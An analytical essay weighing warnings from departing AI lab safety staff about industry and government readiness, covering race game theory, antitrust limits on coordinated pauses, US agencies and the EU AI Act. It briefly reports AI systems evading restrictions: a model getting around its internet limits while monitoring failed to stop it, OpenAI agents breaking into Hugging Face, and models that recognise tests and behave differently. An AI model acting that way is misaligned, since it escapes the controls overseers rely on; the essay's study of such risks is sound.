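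Being able to undo a failure matters because small risks add up over many launches. Let *p* be the chance that any one launch leads to a failure of a given kind. If the launches are independent, the chance of at least one such failure in *n* launches is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With an invented figure of 1% per launch, that chance is about 11% over the 12 launches that Robinson worked on and about 40% over 50 launches. A company could accept those odds if the failure were an outage that its engineers could repair the same day. If the failure were permanent, 1% per launch would be far too high, and learning from the failure would not help anyone.

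The weakest part of the argument is probably the claim that failures must grow. A more capable model could also be more reliable, and safeguards could improve as quickly as the models do, in which case the worst failure might stay about the same size. Robinson also needs the premise that safety is falling behind, and Reuters reported his warning that AI capabilities were advancing faster than researchers' understanding of alignment. Someone who rejects that premise can accept the rest of the argument and still think gradual release is fine for now.

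### Which parts are about OpenAI

Robinson wrote that his former colleagues were smart and tried to make good choices, but that as the company "sprints from one launch to the next" it was failing to take the care he thought it needed. He knew this first-hand because he had written or supervised the paperwork for those launches, but he could not have known it about Google DeepMind. 爱范儿 reports that in three and a half years at OpenAI he never met a colleague with experience of aviation safety, nuclear safety or risk control in finance. This observation is also first-hand and limited to OpenAI. He may have missed a few people at a company that size, but somebody in his job would probably have come across such colleagues.

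He blamed the culture of Silicon Valley, which he thought had succeeded through extreme self-confidence and lacked the humility that dangerous technology requires. That would apply to any lab that grew up there, and he would surely repeat it about Anthropic. He had no inside view of Anthropic's culture, though there was some public evidence. 爱范儿 notes that Anthropic had admitted to accidentally switching off its own safeguards through a configuration error. That one lapse shows that OpenAI isn't alone in making such mistakes, but it is weak evidence for a theory about the culture of a whole region.

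The essay places a first-hand report on OpenAI within a general theory that Robinson was no better placed to prove than other well-informed people. Most headlines treated the theory as if it had the same authority as the report.

### The nuclear-plant remedy

Robinson wanted frontier labs to run more like nuclear power stations or busy airports. *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants* (Chen, 2026) quotes him as saying that this involves "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning". People will always make mistakes, so the aim is to prevent any single mistake from leading to disaster. "AI companies don't know how – but other people do", Robinson wrote. In one of OpenAI's incidents that year, the monitoring system alerted staff that a model had got around its internet restrictions but did not shut the model down as its designers had intended.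 A nuclear engineer would probably have asked for a second, independent cut-off.

That is true of the cut-off, but other people do not know how to align a superintelligence. Engineers can plan for a reactor's failures because they understand the physics and have decades of operating records. Robinson accepted that nothing similar exists for AI. He called for a new science of alignment before anyone builds much stronger models, because the field lacks a full definition of alignment and models may be able to tell when they are being tested and behave accordingly. Borrowed discipline would help against misconfigured safeguards and alarms that don't stop anything, but much less against a model that hides what it is doing. For that problem, he proposed a research programme but had no method.

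The title of Chen's article inadvertently points to another difficulty, which is that Robinson did not mainly ask for regulation. The News International reports that he thought rules and new laws would not be enough and wanted the debate to go deeper, to culture. But nuclear operators did not become careful through humility alone, since they need a licence and inspectors can shut them down. A lab that adopted the same habits voluntarily could drop them as soon as a rival launched something better. Brundage's complaint that AI companies write their own rules seems to apply to Robinson's remedy too.

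### OpenAI's reply and the case for gradual release

OpenAI answered that it was making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage and secure, and said "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down". Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* that the company said it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring of models.

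This reply is more relevant than the one Kokotajlo received because it addresses readiness directly. If OpenAI never let capability exceed its safeguards, it would be ready at every step, and Robinson would be wrong. But the reply leaves out what triggers a pause. Pausing because tests found a problem before launch is more or less what Robinson asked for, while pausing because a model has already escaped its limits is still trial and error. OpenAI's pauses and cancellations in the autumn of 2026 included both kinds.

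OpenAI has made a fuller case for learning from gradual release in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, which describes a model it had trained to work on long tasks. The company gave the model to a limited group of its own staff, who ran into new kinds of failure that its tests before deployment had not caught. It then paused access and turned the failures into new tests. It also began to monitor whole sequences of actions, because steps that each look permissible can still lead to a bad outcome together. It then restored limited access. According to OpenAI, improving the model's results on tests built from real incidents led to safer behaviour once the model was back in production.

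The company concluded that iterative deployment is valuable, and there is a good argument for this. The existing tests missed the failures, and more planning of the same kind might have missed them too, since planners can't write a test for something they haven't imagined. A small group of users inside the company found them with little effort. Aviation, which Robinson held up as a model, became as safe as it is partly because investigators studied crashes. On this view, a lab that avoided every small failure would reach the most powerful systems with no experience of how such systems fail.

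However, the same episode can also support Robinson's argument. OpenAI wrongly concluded from its tests that the model was fit for staff to use. The company could pause and rebuild only because the model had done nothing permanent in the meantime. If a much more capable model wrongly passes its tests, there might not be time to build a second version after its first failure.

The disagreement depends on whether small failures resemble large ones and reliably come before them. If they do, gradual release gives warning, and a lab that stopped using it would be less prepared. If a model can behave well in every small trial and then fail badly when it has the means to, the trials create false confidence. Robinson's remark about models that recognise tests is an argument for the second possibility. OpenAI's post is evidence for the first, but only for failures that people could survive and study,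 which are the only failures such a post could report.

### What became of the teams

Three of these four people saw OpenAI dissolve a team that worked on preparation, or left soon after it did.

| Team | When it ended | Leader | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | May 2024 | Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike | Both resigned, and OpenAI folded the team into its broader research |
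| AGI Readiness | October 2024 | Miles Brundage | He resigned, and Campbell left soon afterwards |
| Mission Alignment | February 2026, after 16 months | Joshua Achiam | He became "chief futurist" and left in July |

Gizmodo described Mission Alignment as the apparent successor to Superalignment. Going by its dates, it could equally have succeeded AGI Readiness, because 16 months before February 2026 is October 2024, when Brundage left. Either way, the job of preparing OpenAI for much more powerful AI passed through several teams in under two years. *OpenAI 2024-2025* describes the responsibilities of Achiam's new post as undefined.

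The closure of a safety team proves little on its own, though critics tend to treat each one as proof that OpenAI cares less about safety. Fast-growing companies reorganise all the time, and an outsider would need to know how often OpenAI breaks up its product teams before concluding that safety teams fare worse. Moving safety researchers into ordinary teams can even be an improvement, if it brings them into the meetings where people make decisions. An outsider would also need to know whether the same people still do the work, whether they have the resources, and whether anyone still has the job of telling the executives that the company is not ready.

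Some members of the Superalignment team carried on elsewhere at OpenAI, but both leaders and many colleagues left. The team was reportedly short of computing power while it still existed, so OpenAI seems to have cut this work, or never fully funded it, well before dissolving the team. An intact team is therefore weak evidence of preparation too, and anyone who had judged OpenAI's preparation in early 2024 by whether it had a Superalignment team would have been badly misled.

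AGI Readiness is a more mixed case. OpenAI's Preparedness team, set up in 2023 to track catastrophic risks from the company's models, also covered part of its work. The Preparedness Framework outlasted all three teams in the table. After Leike left, OpenAI also announced a safety and security committee to make recommendations on all its projects, and in August 2024 it put Zico Kolter, a professor who works on AI security, on its board. So the company continued to prepare, but the closure removed the adviser whose job was to judge its readiness for AGI. Campbell's remark that she had nowhere to continue her work is direct evidence that some of the research did not move elsewhere in the company.

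There is too little public evidence to draw a conclusion about Mission Alignment. According to Tech Brew, when the New Yorker asked in 2026 to speak to researchers working on existential safety, an OpenAI representative seemed confused and replied, "That's not, like, a thing." However, OpenAI still employed alignment researchers, since it dismissed some of them that autumn.

Robinson's comparison with nuclear plants suggests a stricter standard than safety work continuing somewhere. A backup must not fail for the same reason as the thing it protects. Safety researchers who report to managers with a launch date to meet, however capable, are under the same pressure as those managers. A separate team can avoid this if it has the resources to do its work and the authority to delay a launch. Leike had a separate team but reportedly lacked the resources. Brundage could advise the executives but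 did not claim any power to stop them.

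## Claims that no lab can prepare properly while labs compete

Steven Adler, Jacob Coxon and Bilal Chughtai all blamed competition, more than the failings of any one company, for leaving AI companies unprepared. A safety team with the power to delay a launch may still lose the argument if a rival is about to launch something similar. If they are right, neither better managers at OpenAI nor moving every good safety researcher to Anthropic would be enough.

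### What the three of them said

Adler left OpenAI late in 2024, after four years, and announced it on X on 27 January 2025. In his post, which Nolan (2025) quotes in *Another OpenAI researcher quits*, he called an AGI race "a very risky gamble, with huge downside" and wrote, "No lab has a solution to AI alignment today." He added that the faster the labs raced, the less likely anyone was to find one in time. He was claiming that nobody had solved alignment by January 2025, which is much weaker than claiming that nobody would.

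He described the situation as "a really bad equilibrium" in which a lab may sincerely want to develop AGI responsibly, but others can cut corners to catch up, which pushes everyone to go faster. On the same day, Sam Altman said OpenAI would bring forward some of its releases in response to the Chinese company DeepSeek, which had apparently matched the leading American models at a fraction of the cost. This is a small example of a competitor changing a lab's schedule, though it doesn't show that anyone at OpenAI skipped a safety test.

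Coxon resigned from Anthropic in a thread on X on Tuesday 8 September 2026, although *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) dates the resignation to the Monday. *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026) reproduces the thread, in which Coxon criticises both of his former employers. He wrote that many people at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". People at Anthropic, he wrote, understood the stakes well but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed that no one else would act responsibly.

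Coxon's complaint about Anthropic matters more for a claim about the whole industry than his complaint about OpenAI does. If people at OpenAI haven't grasped the danger, somebody could explain it to them, but by his account Anthropic's staff had already grasped it and were racing anyway. According to The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026), he considered Anthropic the more cautious company when he moved there, and still thought its efforts were genuine when he left.

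Coxon called accepting the race a "hubristic gamble" that nobody should launch from a private company's chat channels. He thought that trying to "speedrun alignment" would require extraordinary confidence that no better course existed. Adler wrote as if the labs were stuck, whereas Coxon thought they had given up on the alternatives too early.

Chughtai announced his departure from Google DeepMind on X and LinkedIn the following Monday. According to 凤凰网, he wrote that he had seen AI's development at first hand at Google and sincerely believed it could kill everyone. In Kanchwala's fuller account of the post, Chughtai argued that people still know very little about how to train AI systems to want what humans want, and that capabilities were improving faster than alignment. He cited the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents as an example. Kanchwala mentions no complaint about Google's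 own safety work. The Hugging Face break-in was public news, so Chughtai's time at Google adds less to his warning than the headlines implied.

### The argument in steps

The three statements overlap enough to combine into one argument:

1. No lab has a reliable method for aligning systems much more capable than today's.
2. Developing one takes time, and probably more than a racing lab will have.
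3. A lab that slows down alone will be overtaken by less careful rivals.
4. So no lab will be ready by its own efforts.

All of this is in Adler's post. Chughtai argued mainly for the first two steps, and Coxon presented the third as what people at Anthropic believe.

The argument shows at most that a lab can't be both ready and first. A lab that slowed down might eventually become ready, but by then a rival would already have built the AI that the lab was preparing for. The argument also doesn't rule out labs becoming ready through an agreement or a law, which is why all three departing researchers wanted one or the other.

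### A race between two labs

A simple game shows how sensible people could end up in this position. Two labs each decide whether to be careful or to rush. The numbers below are invented and show how well each lab does by its own standards, with lab A's result first.

| | Lab B is careful | Lab B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A is careful** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Lab A rushes** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Lab B is careful, Lab A gets 3 by being careful and 4 by rushing. If B rushes, A gets 0 by being careful and 1 by rushing. A therefore does better by rushing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both rush and get 1, although both could have got 3 by being careful. Promises don't help, because each lab would gain by breaking them. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applies the term to the real labs.

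Now suppose inspectors can tell when a lab rushes, and rushing carries a penalty of 2. A lab that rushes alone gets 2 instead of 4, which is less than the 3 it would get by being careful. If both rush, each gets −1, so a lab whose rival rushes does better by being careful and getting 0. Being careful is now better whatever the other lab does, so both labs get 3 and neither is penalized.

How often inspectors catch rushers matters as much as the size of the penalty. In either column, rushing is worth 1 more than being careful, so a lab will hold back only if the expected penalty is more than 1. If inspectors catch a rusher with probability *q*, the expected penalty is 2*q*, which exceeds 1 only when *q* is above one half. If *q* is below one half, both labs go back to rushing.

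The penalty also has to apply to both labs. If only A faces it, A is careful and B rushes, so A gets 0 and B gets 4. American officials fear something like this with China. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports the US Treasury's objection: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause."

The 4 is the least certain number in the table. A lab that rushes alone gets it only if winning seems worth the risk of disaster, and Coxon wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone. If a lab took that risk seriously, it might value a reckless win at 2. It would then prefer to be careful when its rival was careful (3 against 2) and to rush when its rival rushed (1 against 0). Game theorists call this an assurance game. Each lab does what it expects the other to do, so good evidence that its rival is being careful may be enough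 to make it careful too, without any penalty for rushing.

Anthropic has claimed to have roughly these preferences. In June 2026, its research institute wrote that the company would probably slow down or pause if the other leading developers verifiably did the same. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) points out how unusual this is for a market leader. A lab in a prisoner's dilemma would keep rushing even if its rivals stopped. But Anthropic risked nothing by making the offer, since its rivals were not going to accept it, so the offer is weak evidence of what the company would do.

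Real labs also face this choice more than once. Suppose that once any lab rushes, every lab rushes from then on. Rushing then gains a lab 1 now but loses it 2 in every later round, so a lab has no reason to rush as long as the chance of another round is always at least one in three. Rivals in ordinary industries sometimes keep a truce in this way. The truce breaks down if people think the next round will be the last. In a Wall Street Journal interview carried by To Vima, Coxon said many of his colleagues in the industry had begun to use words like "endgame".

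### Whether anyone has a method

The claim that no lab knows how to align much more capable AI is the best supported part of the argument. By September 2026, people with strong commercial reasons to deny it agreed with it. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, as writing that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, who lead research teams at Anthropic, publicly backed Coxon.

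Pachocki's version is milder than Adler's, since "for much longer" suggests that existing methods would work for a little while. Nolan reports that executives at OpenAI and Anthropic go further and see no inherent conflict between safety and capability, because more powerful models also seem better at doing what users intend most of the time. They concede that the consequences can be worse when such a model goes wrong. Safety therefore improves with capability only if failures become rarer faster than they become more harmful. For example, if a hypothetical new model misbehaved a tenth as often as the old one but did a hundred times as much damage each time, the expected harm would be ten times greater, even though the new model would look better in nearly every test.

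### Whether more time would help

The second premise is harder to test because nobody can say how long an unsolved problem will take to solve. The main objection to it is that extra time helps little without the right models to study. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), which Anthropic's chief executive published four days after Coxon resigned, argues that slowing down made little sense in 2023 because the models of that time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. Amodei compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. If he is right, some of the racing since then produced the models that alignment researchers needed.

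That counts against the claim that slower development would always have been safer. It has little bearing on the present, and Amodei doesn't claim otherwise. He thinks there is a great deal to learn from current models, and that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. He and Adler therefore agree that more time would be valuable now.

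AI can also speed up alignment research. But if it doubles the speed of all research, the dangerous system and the method for aligning it arrive in the same order as before, only sooner. Alignment research catches up only if it speeds up more than other research, or if the labs move people and computing power into it. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes as thezvi, argues in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that all the labs invest far too little in alignment even from a selfish point of view. This would weaken the race argument, because competition is not what stops a lab that could do much more safety work without falling behind.

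### Whether a lab that slows alone will be overtaken

Felstead cites METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, which found that the length of the software tasks AI can complete on its own doubles roughly every four months. If one lab paused for six months, or one and a half doublings, while its rivals kept to that trend, their models would handle tasks about 2.8 times as long as its own. After a two-week pause, the rivals' models would handle tasks only about 8% longer.

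OpenAI halted training of its latest models for two weeks in August 2026, according to The Straits Times. On 28 August it began to train a model it described as significantly more powerful than the best one it had released. There is no sign that the pause set it back much, which is about what we would expect from the arithmetic. Pachocki wrote in an essay on OpenAI's website that the company would "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed". So a lab can slow down alone for a short time, but the third premise is about slowdowns long enough to solve a hard research problem, and no lab has tried one.

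In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank, called on all labs to pause their largest training runs for six months, and none did. Felstead thinks this was because none could be confident that the others would follow. In February 2026 Anthropic removed its written pledge to halt development of its models if it could not control their risks. It argued that if it paused alone, less cautious rivals would dominate and the industry would be less safe. That argument is the third premise almost word for word, and the lab with the most careful reputation has adopted it as company policy. This is good evidence that labs believe the premise, but the belief could also help to make it true, because a rival that sees Anthropic drop its pledge has less reason to hold back.

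Felstead notes that each lab may believe it is more careful than its competitors and conclude that it should keep going. If two labs each think the other is less careful, at least one of them is mistaken and could let the other go first without making anything worse. Companies are poor judges of their own virtue, so an outsider would want some evidence of who is more careful before accepting this as a reason to race.

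Some labs are also further ahead than others, which the game leaves out. A lab with a six-month lead could spend five months of it on safety work and still be first. It would have to know the size of its lead and be willing to give most of it up, which Mowshowitz doubts will happen often. Still, "no lab can prepare properly" is too strong a claim when one lab is comfortably ahead, and it fits a close race better.

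### How much the leavers could know

None of the three could report firsthand on every lab. Adler had worked at OpenAI and Chughtai at Google DeepMind. Coxon had worked at two labs, but he joined Anthropic only in 2026, so he had spent less than nine months there, and he worked on pretraining.

This objection matters less for most of the argument than it would for Robinson's or Leike's complaints. Felstead is an antitrust scholar who has never claimed inside knowledge, and he describes the race as clearly as Coxon does. Outsiders can see when labs bring releases forward and drop pledges. The objection does apply to what Coxon wrote about people's motives. Outsiders can't check whether OpenAI's staff understand the stakes, and his comparison of the two cultures rests on the people he happened to work with. But if he is wrong and OpenAI's staff understand the danger as well as Anthropic's do,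 the race argument gets stronger, because more people would be racing despite knowing the danger.

### Anthropic's reply and its case for taking part

Anthropic at first made no comment on Coxon's departure. A spokesperson then told CNN that the company had always been open about AI's "enormous benefits and unprecedented risks" and continued to build models with some of the strongest safeguards in the industry, as Gold, Goillandeau and Goldman (2026) report in *Another AI employee quits over safety concerns*. This hardly answers Coxon, who said that a company could have the best safeguards in the industry and still be gambling.

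The company added that the world would benefit if the industry adopted "a lawful, verifiable way to work together to pace how we release powerful models". In saying so, it conceded most of Coxon's argument, since a company that could prepare on its own would not need its rivals to slow down too. But an agreement that covered only releases would not stop a lab from internally using systems that improve themselves, which were the kind Coxon was worried about.

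Anthropic's general case for taking part predates this exchange. Amodei argues that refusing to build AI would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers, while building it too fast would be reckless. So the company tries to show that a careful developer can also succeed commercially, which should lead others to compete on safety. He calls this a "race to the top". Pachocki gave a different reason to keep building. He said the world will need powerful, aligned AI to defend itself against dangerous AI (quoted in Willison, 2026), but warned that this must not become an excuse for recklessness.

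In the game, a race to the top replaces the penalty for rushing with a reward for being careful. A reward of more than 1 would work just as well, if customers, recruits or regulators provided it. There is some evidence that rivals respond to Anthropic's example, at least with promises. In his essay, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators the same sort of access that employees have, and Grech (2026), in *Dario Is Right*, records that within hours Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

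Some evidence also counts against the race to the top, including Amodei's own words. In a January 2026 essay that Lockwood quotes, he wrote that the intensity of the race would make it increasingly hard to focus on the risk of AI acting on its own, and that "the only solution is legislation". He would not have written that if he had expected the race to the top to succeed. Anthropic removed its pause pledge a month later, which suggests that it didn't expect the market to reward it for stopping. Anthropic also gave every other lab another strong competitor when it entered the field in 2021.

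Whether a careful leading lab does more good by staying in the race than by leaving depends mostly on what would happen if it left. Anthropic's institute wrote that a pause by one company "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the wider deliberation that is missing. That seems right, and Coxon's thread doesn't contradict it, since he did not ask Anthropic to shut down while the others carried on. He thinks no company can responsibly build AI that surpasses humans without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown, and Anthropic now says it wants a coordinated slowdown too. They disagree about what to do in the meantime, because Anthropic continues to build and Coxon considers that a gamble.

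### What insiders want to do about it

Adler asked the labs to be candid about which safety regulations would stop the race. Chughtai wanted the companies to accept more transparency and to coordinate on a pace that society could safely absorb. Coxon was optimistic about agreements between American labs and thought the Hugging Face attack had made them more viable. He was less hopeful about preventing a global race, and said preventing one might take "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities".

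Many frontier lab employees who had not resigned had already asked for something similar in "Pacing the Frontier", a letter published on 28 July 2026. They wrote that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, that capabilities could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the systems, and that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to back international work on the technical and governance tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier".

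This was a request to make slowing down possible, though some press reports describe it as a call to slow down. Fortune (2026) more accurately described tools to slow AI development "if it ever becomes necessary". The cautious wording helped attract signatures. A first-day copy of the list, which akrolsmir (2026) saved as *Pacing the Frontier*, has 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. Willison later counted 1,324. They include Amodei, Pachocki and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety and alignment, as well as Jan Leike, who signed as an Anthropic employee two years after leaving OpenAI.

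The letter shows that people still working at the labs also hold the third premise. It wasn't a staff rebellion, since OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it and, according to Axios, Altman said OpenAI had helped to shape its language. Mowshowitz reproduces an early count that compares the signatures with each company's staff on LinkedIn. By that measure, about 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. These are shares of all staff, including people in sales and accounts, and the organisers seem to have concentrated on senior people, so the figures are weak evidence of what the average researcher thinks.

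Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has warned about AI for many years, thought the letter was too soft. He objected that better security and oversight would do little against a self-improving superintelligence, and that the wording let readers imagine something much milder than many signatories feared. His criticism is fair, though a blunter letter would presumably have had fewer signatures.

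Amodei's essay offers a more detailed three-part plan that matches what the game requires fairly well. Evaluators inside each lab would provide the verification. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Their governments would then try to bring in authoritarian states, as far as possible, so that the limits applied to both sides. He uses "pacing" to mean giving companies enough time to align and safeguard their models, and having outsiders confirm that they have done so. He says explicitly that it does not mean halting training.

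American competition law is an obstacle to a joint pause. The Sherman Act forbids agreements that restrain trade, and when competitors agree to limit output, courts usually condemn the deal without considering any justification for it. A joint pause closely resembles such a deal. Safety may not be a defence, because the Supreme Court rejected a similar argument from an association of engineers that had banned competitive bidding. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, worries that fear of antitrust action could deter labs even from testing safety jointly and sharing information.

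The legal risk of a coordinated pause depends on its design. *Coordinated Pausing*, by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, proposes four versions of a scheme in which a lab stops work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities, other labs pause work on similar models, and all of them resume once the danger has been dealt with.

| Version | What a lab loses by rushing | Antitrust risk, in Felstead's view |
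|---|---|---|
| Each lab pauses voluntarily, under public pressure | Some goodwill | Low, because there is no agreement |
| The labs agree among themselves to pause | Whatever the agreement specifies | High |
| Each lab contracts with one shared auditor, who triggers the pauses | Whatever the contracts specify | Lower than for a direct agreement, but still real |
| The law requires the tests and the pauses | Legal penalties | Largely disappears |

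The companies can safely adopt the voluntary version today, but it does the least to change their incentives to compete. Commitments, verification and consequences for cheating would make a pause hold, but a prosecutor would also use them to prove an illegal agreement. Felstead doesn't want a general exemption for AI companies, because rivals allowed to hold back products for safety could also do so to protect their profits. Amodei himself says one benefit of coordinated pacing is that the companies would not have to sacrifice "commercial advantage".

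A law would avoid the antitrust problem and provide the penalty, but Felstead thinks Congress is unlikely to pass one soon. The July letter's signatories had addressed their request to the US government. Within two days of Amodei publishing his plan in September, President Trump rejected pacing and said it would give China an advantage.

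## Claims that the world is unprepared

The labs' preparation depends partly on people outside them, because a joint slowdown would need governments to permit it and probably to enforce it. Brundage and Kokotajlo both said in 2024 that the world was not ready. But the world is not a single organization, so nobody can check the claim until someone specifies which institutions or groups have to be ready.

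### Four meanings of "the world"

| Who has to be ready | What that would take | The gap Brundage named |
|---|---|---|
| Individual governments | Staff, money and legal powers to find out what labs are doing and stop them if necessary | Funding for two American agencies, and putting the EU's AI Act into practice |
| Governments together | Agreements that rivals can verify | International cooperation |
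| Economies and political systems | A way to live with much less paid work | Politics and culture unprepared for that future |
| The public | Enough understanding to press for any of this | Too little debate, and a habit of dismissing the industry's warnings as hype |

A country could do well on one row and badly on another if, for example, it had an excellent AI regulator but did not know how to support people who had lost their jobs. The last row is the hardest to measure. Coxon's resignation thread passed 100 million views within days, according to Fortune (2026), but many people can see a warning without learning much about what it means.

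Most of the specific gaps in Brundage's post are American, understandably, since the leading labs are American or American-owned. As a result, the gaps he describes in the world's readiness are often gaps in a few Washington offices. He thought that nobody yet had all the policy ideas the world needed, but that some areas lacked only awareness or political will. His examples of such areas were the US AI Safety Institute and the Bureau of Industry and Security. These are a fair test of whether governments listened, because Congress only had to fund them.

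### The American testing centre

Brundage wanted Congress to "robustly fund" the AI Safety Institute, a small body in the Commerce Department, so that the government could think more clearly about AI. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* quotes the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, complaining at the time of "censorship and regulations" under the guise of national security. The institute is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

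*Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026), an Associated Press investigation, found the centre struggling that November. It gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives and only about 1.5 times what Brundage's nonprofit, AVERI, hoped to spend each year. The government hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days. His replacement resigned a few months later, and the head of the parent institute has been filling in.

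The centre has also stopped publishing its reports on the safety of AI systems, and in August Congress began asking why. Two former officials say its staff now report informally to a White House office. Critics worry that political appointees could alter or tone down findings that embarrass the industry, though others think that being closer to the president might bring the centre more money.

The centre's access to models, however, has improved. Platformer reported in May 2026 that Google, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to let it see new models early. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that a House committee advanced a bill in June that would give the centre a basis in law and authorise its funding. Congress would still have to appropriate the money separately.

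So government testers can see more than they could in 2024, but less of what they find is available to anyone else. The rest of the federal system relies heavily on the companies' goodwill. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) describes how an executive order, a bipartisan draft bill and OpenAI's proposal for a federal framework all appeared within days of each other in June 2026. But in September President Trump asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact, and ABC News notes that his administration has not explained how it will monitor them.

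### The agency that tracks chips

The Bureau of Industry and Security enforces American export controls, including those on advanced AI chips. Brundage cared about the bureau because chips are unusually easy to govern. Unlike ideas, they are physical objects that a government can detect and count, and very few companies can make them. He thought the bureau was "severely understaffed and underfunded", and wanted someone in government to have "some idea" of where the chips went after export.

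The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the bureau's funding roughly doubled between fiscal years 2013 and 2024 and that its funded positions rose from 403 to 585. But the bureau spent its latest increases mainly on controls against Russia and on a new office for securing American information technology, so Brundage could reasonably say that too few people were monitoring AI chips.

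In March 2025 the administration withheld $20 million from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), or 10.5% of its budget, and senators of both parties objected, according to Washington Trade & Tariff Letter's *BIS Budget Cuts Draw Further Fire*. The bureau received $235 million for fiscal 2026, and *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)* (Torres, 2026) reports that it then asked for $450 million. The request would pay for 1,077 positions, including 290 more export enforcement agents, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg.

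The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* would provide $414.2 million, about 76% more than the year before and close to what Brundage was asking for. However, the committee was still circulating the bill as a draft on 12 November, six weeks after the fiscal year it covers had begun (Senate Appropriations Committee, 2026).

Even with a bigger budget, officials may not know where the chips are. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee in written testimony in July that penalties for breaking export rules had been "anemic" before Trump took office and that officials had been rubber-stamping licences (Kessler (2026), *FY27 BIS Budget*). Four months later, former Commerce Department officials alleged that the department under Lutnick had failed to act on evidence of chip smuggling (CBS News (2026),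 *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling*). Both accounts could be true, since an agency can punish the smugglers it catches more harshly and still miss others.

On the day that report appeared, the department issued a rule on AI chips for data centres abroad. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) calls it the first policy response to the scandal involving Jensen Huang, the former chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia. According to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026), the rule restricts sales to third-party data centres in countries under an arms embargo and requires licences for five more countries. Since the government was still closing a loophole in November 2026, it did not have firm control of the chips before then, which supports what Brundage said two years earlier.

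### Europe's law

Brundage saw the early implementation of the EU's AI Act as an unusually good opportunity, because legislators had already approved it and he doubted there was time to build new institutions.

Europe now has more in place than the United States does, and more than it had in October 2024, when implementation of the Act had barely begun. The European Commission alone enforces the Act's rules on AI models, as opposed to finished products. Companies can sign a voluntary code of practice, as OpenAI did, and follow it to show that they comply.

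The Act, though, has a gap that matters a great deal for readiness. It requires developers to report serious incidents, but Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* explains that its definition of a serious incident is about AI systems and fits frontier models badly. The Commission has tried to fix this in its guidelines, which also count a serious cybersecurity breach involving a model as an incident. But the guidelines are only the Commission's interpretation, and neither they nor the code are binding. A lab that had such a breach might therefore argue that it had nothing to report.

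### International cooperation and the Manchester Compact

Brundage was most critical of the ideas for international policy. He thought some were bad, such as racing a rival country as fast as possible, and others, such as a "CERN for AI", were too vague to judge. He expected Western countries to stay well ahead of China, but thought authoritarian states had enough computing power to build very sophisticated systems, so winning the race would not remove the need to cooperate. He also feared that a zero-sum contest would encourage labs to cut corners and would increase the risk of an attack on Taiwan, which produces much of the world's chip supply.

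Governments have since reached an agreement that is nearly the opposite of what he had in mind. At the G20 summit in November 2025, which Trump boycotted, Indian prime minister Narendra Modi called for a global compact on AI. Deccan Herald reports that this went against the American position, which rejected centralised control by international bodies. The following September, under American leadership, all G20 members backed *The AI Prosperity Compact* (2026). TechRepublic's *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators* (2026) summarises the common ground as caution about creating new regulatory systems for AI.

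China and Russia also supported this agreement, so rivals can evidently sign the same document on AI, though this one was easy to sign because it was an agreement to do little. In the same week, according to The Star's *US strikes light-touch AI regulation accord with G20 members* (2026), a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster accused the United States of using safety boundaries to assert control over the technology, and singled out Anthropic. Brundage had wanted to find a way for other countries not to see Western AI as a threat, which clearly has not happened.

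Britain has made the most ambitious official proposal. On 30 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for a "Manchester Compact", which he hopes to agree during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails:

- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers report incidents quickly and are open with governments and the public about risks.
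- Independent experts can check that developers are managing those risks.
- The public can be confident that AI serves good purposes and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

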